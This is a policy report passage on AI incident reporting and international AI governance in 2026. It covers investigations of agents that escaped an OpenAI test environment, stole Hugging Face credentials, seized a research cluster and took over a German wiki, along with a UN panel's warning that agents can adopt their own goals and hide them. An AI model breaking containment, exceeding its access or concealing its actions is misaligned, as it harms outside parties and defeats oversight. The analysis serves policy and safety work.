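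OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's new AI framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. October's voluntary federal guidance does ask companies to notify the government of such incidents.

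### Agencies with older powers

With no AI regulator to investigate, experts invited by the companies did much of the fact-finding, and each company could decide how much of its own conduct they would see. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events between 26 June and 13 July, excluding the first breakout in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for its own cases, with eight weeks of access and permission for employees to share confidential information.

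Officials with general powers tried to fill the gap. On 4 August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and criticised it for not confirming that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation. Members of Congress sent letters requesting a briefing and records, but such letters are not legally binding.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can legally compel companies to provide information. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

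The FTC did not need a new law, because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. That makes it a useful stopgap, but consumer protection is an awkward basis for supervising AI tests. The FTC is better suited to establishing what a company did wrong than to taking the first report of an incident. It would ask whether the company had misled its customers about safety, whereas an emergency office would ask whether the agents were still running and who else was in danger.

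### December's cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI were much more careful with a different kind of discovery. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first. They named no algorithms, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public.

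Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the findings do not affect. The United States also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This gave officials time to start protecting important systems before the public, and potential attackers, heard the news.

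The conditions for a private warning were unusually favourable. The researchers could see that a broken cipher was a national security matter, and the NSA was an obvious agency to tell. Security researchers also have a long tradition of warning the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it. Perhaps most importantly, the discovery made the companies look capable, whereas a runaway agent would have made its developer look careless. The case shows that private warning can work between a company and a government, and between two allies, but it is weaker evidence that companies would report embarrassing news as promptly.

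A drawback of this secrecy is that governments outside the group of allies have to accept the companies' reassurances without being able to check them, even though banks and hospitals in many countries use the same cryptography.

### A single recipient

The events of 20 July are the best argument for a named recipient. OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Once the two companies shared what they knew, they connected their findings within a day.

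If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both been reporting to one competent office, that office could already have had OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July when Hugging Face's report arrived, and might have connected the two companies' reports by 16 July. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI, where they gained control of a research cluster on 19 July. The office would have needed staff who understood both companies' reports and the right to ask OpenAI for more information, so a mailbox in a state emergency agency would probably not have been enough.

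The German wiki incident is the clearest case for sharing facts across borders. An American company's agents took over a website in Germany, and the public learned about it months later from independent researchers. No agreement like the 1986 nuclear convention required anyone to warn Germany. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act already lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so the United States and its allies could start sharing without a new treaty.

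Public databases are no substitute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps an AI incident monitor. Its entry on the summer's events, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a press article. The entry lists the cloud company Modal among the companies breached, but Modal says its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI's report describes a break-in to one customer's application there. A foreign official who relied on the entry might warn the wrong people.

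### The incidents nobody has reported

The companies in these cases were willing and able to shut their models down, so nobody had to force a developer to stop or contain a system that had spread beyond its developer's reach. A government could therefore fix every reporting problem described here and still be unprepared for a catastrophe.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays inside their own systems. CNAS (2026) concludes that the public cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg". The wiki episode supports this view, since it became public only after outsiders reconstructed deleted pages.

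A developer that searches 481 million records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches, so nobody can use the number of disclosed incidents to rank the companies or to judge whether the problem is growing. Any reporting law should require developers to search their records regularly and to tell the government how they searched, even when they find nothing.

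## The record of international bodies so far

Outside the European Union, no international body can make an AI company search its records or report an incident. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but the convention concerns human rights, exempts national security and lets each government decide how to apply it to private firms. Otherwise, governments have set up bodies that test, study and discuss AI, and have signed declarations that they can ignore without penalty. These efforts have produced useful test methods and a credible account of one serious incident, but hardly any obligations.

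### The network of institutes

A network of national AI institutes is the nearest thing to an international working group on testing. The Australian government traces it to a statement that governments issued at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The network began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

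The network members' founding mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), consists almost entirely of things they "plan" and "intend" to do. They would share research results "as appropriate" and work "in line with our mandates", so a member could share nothing without breaching the statement.

They have nevertheless run joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. In the second, members tested two other models in ten languages and found that the safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Anyone could download the models used in both tests, so the network did not need a company's permission. In the third, in 2025, members tested AI agents.

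The finding about test set-ups would matter under a treaty that allowed only models that pass a safety test. An American and a Chinese institute could get different results from the same model without either cheating, and each government would suspect the other.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of name to a new focus on long-term priorities. The change probably also made membership easier for the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

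The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, 20 months after it was founded. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and log the results. It is voluntary and meant for independent evaluators.

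Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members work towards agreement on companies' safety frameworks, which set out what developers will do if a model becomes dangerous. The network's guidance deals with measurement instead. France's institute, writing separately about how to use limited resources, advises evaluators to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The network's members cannot answer that question together because they have not agreed on what should happen when a model fails a test.

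### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes annual reports and shorter briefs on non-military AI. Governments and others discuss these publications at the dialogue, which meets yearly.

The panel has 40 members, no more than two from any one country, who serve as individuals for three years. The secretary-general proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Although a majority of governments can evidently create a UN body over American objections, that majority cannot give the body a right to see an American company's records.

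Some people who want the UN to prepare for AGI think the panel is focusing on the wrong issues. Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, briefed former presidents of the General Assembly in May 2026. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as regretting that the panel has no working group on AGI. One of its groups studies misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and related security and safety issues.

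According to Bengio, most members worry much more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI, but not to name loss of control as a plausible consequence. The resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, so screening out conflicts of interest would not be enough to overcome it.

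Four months later, the panel's first brief examined the Hugging Face breach and focused on loss of control. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel studied. The experts blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

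The missing working group mattered less than Glenn had feared, at least in this case. A group on misalignment can study how people lose control of AI without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. But the brief explained something that had already happened. The panel may not examine a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident, such as fully automated AI research, if most members consider it hypothetical. Its next brief, in November, was about helping countries build their own AI capacity, which is closer to the priorities Bengio described.

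The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Including them is an achievement, though many will contribute little on frontier models until they have staff who can test one. The dialogue produces a summary by its co-chairs and no binding commitments. It meets next in New York in May 2027.

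### Washington and Beijing

The United States has consistently opposed international regulation of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control. At the General Assembly a year later, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). He was also reluctant that September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 Trump again rejected global regulation, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

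The administration does accept some cooperation, however. The United States is still in the network of institutes, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions in Paris in November. The administration seems to object mainly to foreigners having authority over American companies, which leaves room for shared test methods and incident warnings.

China says it wants the UN to lead. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation was still a proposal when the World Internet Conference published its framework that November. Chinese officials have presented it as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, especially with developing countries. They have not presented it as an inspectorate, and an organisation of that kind would not let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories even if every government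 joined.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that economic officials from the two countries discussed a channel for AI concerns in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the wider economic consultations as candid and constructive.

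Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on an incident channel, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

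This may be the year's most valuable agreement, because it is the only one in which the two leading AI powers have promised to warn each other. The players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise wanted such a channel. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

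The US government can also pass on only what it knows, and companies' reports to it are mostly voluntary. If an American developer took two weeks to realise that its agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network, China would hear nothing through the channel for those two weeks and might assume the silence was deliberate. Legally requiring companies to report to their own government would therefore make the channel more useful to both sides.

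### The autumn declarations

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at first, and the number of countries had reached 32 by 20 November. The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

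That institution would resemble the agencies researchers have proposed, so the level of support is encouraging. But the signatories have committed only to exploring it, and neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

President Macron hosted the next initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

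The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call on 9 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Those who did sign qualified most of their promises.

| Promise | Limit |
|---|---|
| Developers support testing by independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
| Developers can shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations within their control |
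| Signatories comply strictly with safety standards | Standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Signatories publish the findings of evaluations | Only findings that are not sensitive |
| Signatories share information on serious incidents | They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The promise on shutdowns is the most useful, because it covers models that a company has not released. The other promises mostly depend on national law. A company that sells in Europe already has to meet the EU's standards, while an American company that uses a model only in its own laboratory may have no official standards to meet. The declaration contains no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks a means of enforcement.

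The signatories published slightly different texts. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas needing immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. Canada may have published an earlier draft. Checking whether others keep their promises is the hardest part of any agreement, and nobody in Paris said how they would do it.

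A public promise can still have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission has often used its power over deceptive practices against firms that broke their own privacy policies. It might do the same to a developer that signed the Paris Call but had no way to shut down a model. Most of the other promises would be much harder to enforce because of phrases such as "where appropriate".

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Its organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed voluntary regional pools of computer chips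 to give every country a basic level of computing power.

Guterres separately asked UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and to develop it within a year, with credible, independent oversight. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot implement the measures alone, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports.

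Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already explained that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, but that it would not be a treaty or regulation. That makes a November 2027 deadline plausible, since governments can agree on advice much faster than on duties. But it is unclear what the independent overseers would oversee if compliance were voluntary. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to finish the work.

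### What has held governments back

The absence of the major powers is the most serious obstacle, because a declaration matters most when it is signed by the countries where the laboratories are. Even if every other UN member signed, most frontier developers would still answer to two governments that had not. Companies can sign for themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris, but they then have to worry about competitors that did not sign.

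The number of forums makes things worse. The Paris Call cites five earlier efforts that it builds on, including G7 and UN meetings. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The UN agencies UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and UNICEF have each run their own AI programmes.

Some overlap is harmless, but it causes a problem in incident reporting. Between 21 September and 23 November, the Finnish-Norwegian call, the agreement between Trump and Xi, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit all included appeals or promises to share information about serious AI incidents. None publicly named an office to receive that information, so a government that learned of a runaway agent might not know whom to notify.

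Consensus rules are another obstacle. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty. In September 2026, ministers were still calling for negotiations to start. The General Assembly avoids this problem by voting, as it did on the scientific panel, but its resolutions generally do not bind states. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions, so no UN body can bind them against their will.

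Funding is also short. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and in February 2026 he gave a target of $3 billion. A large AI company can spend more than that on a single data centre, but the UN has been considering relying on voluntary contributions.

Gill cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). The World Bank counts about 25 countries as low-income, so at least three-quarters of them have no such team to act on an international warning about an AI attack.

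These countries also have little say in the rules. Kenya is the only developing country in the network of institutes. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She wants a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she would make the switch a condition of buying them. She also agreed that if an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, the laboratory behind it should bear the cost.

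Macron made a similar argument on a larger scale, proposing that companies be required to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. This is one of the few ways countries without frontier laboratories can put pressure on those that have them. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is too small a market to impose terms by itself, but a bloc such as the EU can, and the Caribbean states might get further by negotiating together. A kill switch would stop people in Barbados from using a model, but it would not stop an agent running in California from attacking a Barbadian bank.

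### Common facts before binding powers

Supporters of the present bodies would say that it is too early to judge them by what they can compel. Governments cannot write a rule about dangerous models until they measure danger in the same way, and the network's first joint test showed how easily they could get different answers. Governments also need to agree on what has happened. After the Hugging Face breach, a panel appointed by the General Assembly gave them all the same account, with more credibility than any single company or national institute would have had. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) argues that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks already exists.

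This is a good defence of the network and the panel. A powerful agency created in 2024 would have had no agreed tests to apply, and the United States would not have joined it. It is better to keep American experts in a modest network than to lose them in a dispute about authority.

The argument is weaker for incidents. A government can tell its neighbours that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems without a shared benchmark, just as it could report a radioactive leak without a common theory of reactor safety. Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention about five months after Chernobyl. Almost five months after the Hugging Face breach, they have made several promises to share information but have not produced a treaty that requires it.

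Common facts also depend on access to companies' information. The UN panel cannot demand a company's records, so it could study the breach only because OpenAI and outside investigators had disclosed so much. If the next serious incident happens at a company that discloses less, the panel may have very little to report. The panel may therefore need a modest right to information, perhaps limited to serious incidents, before it can establish common facts.
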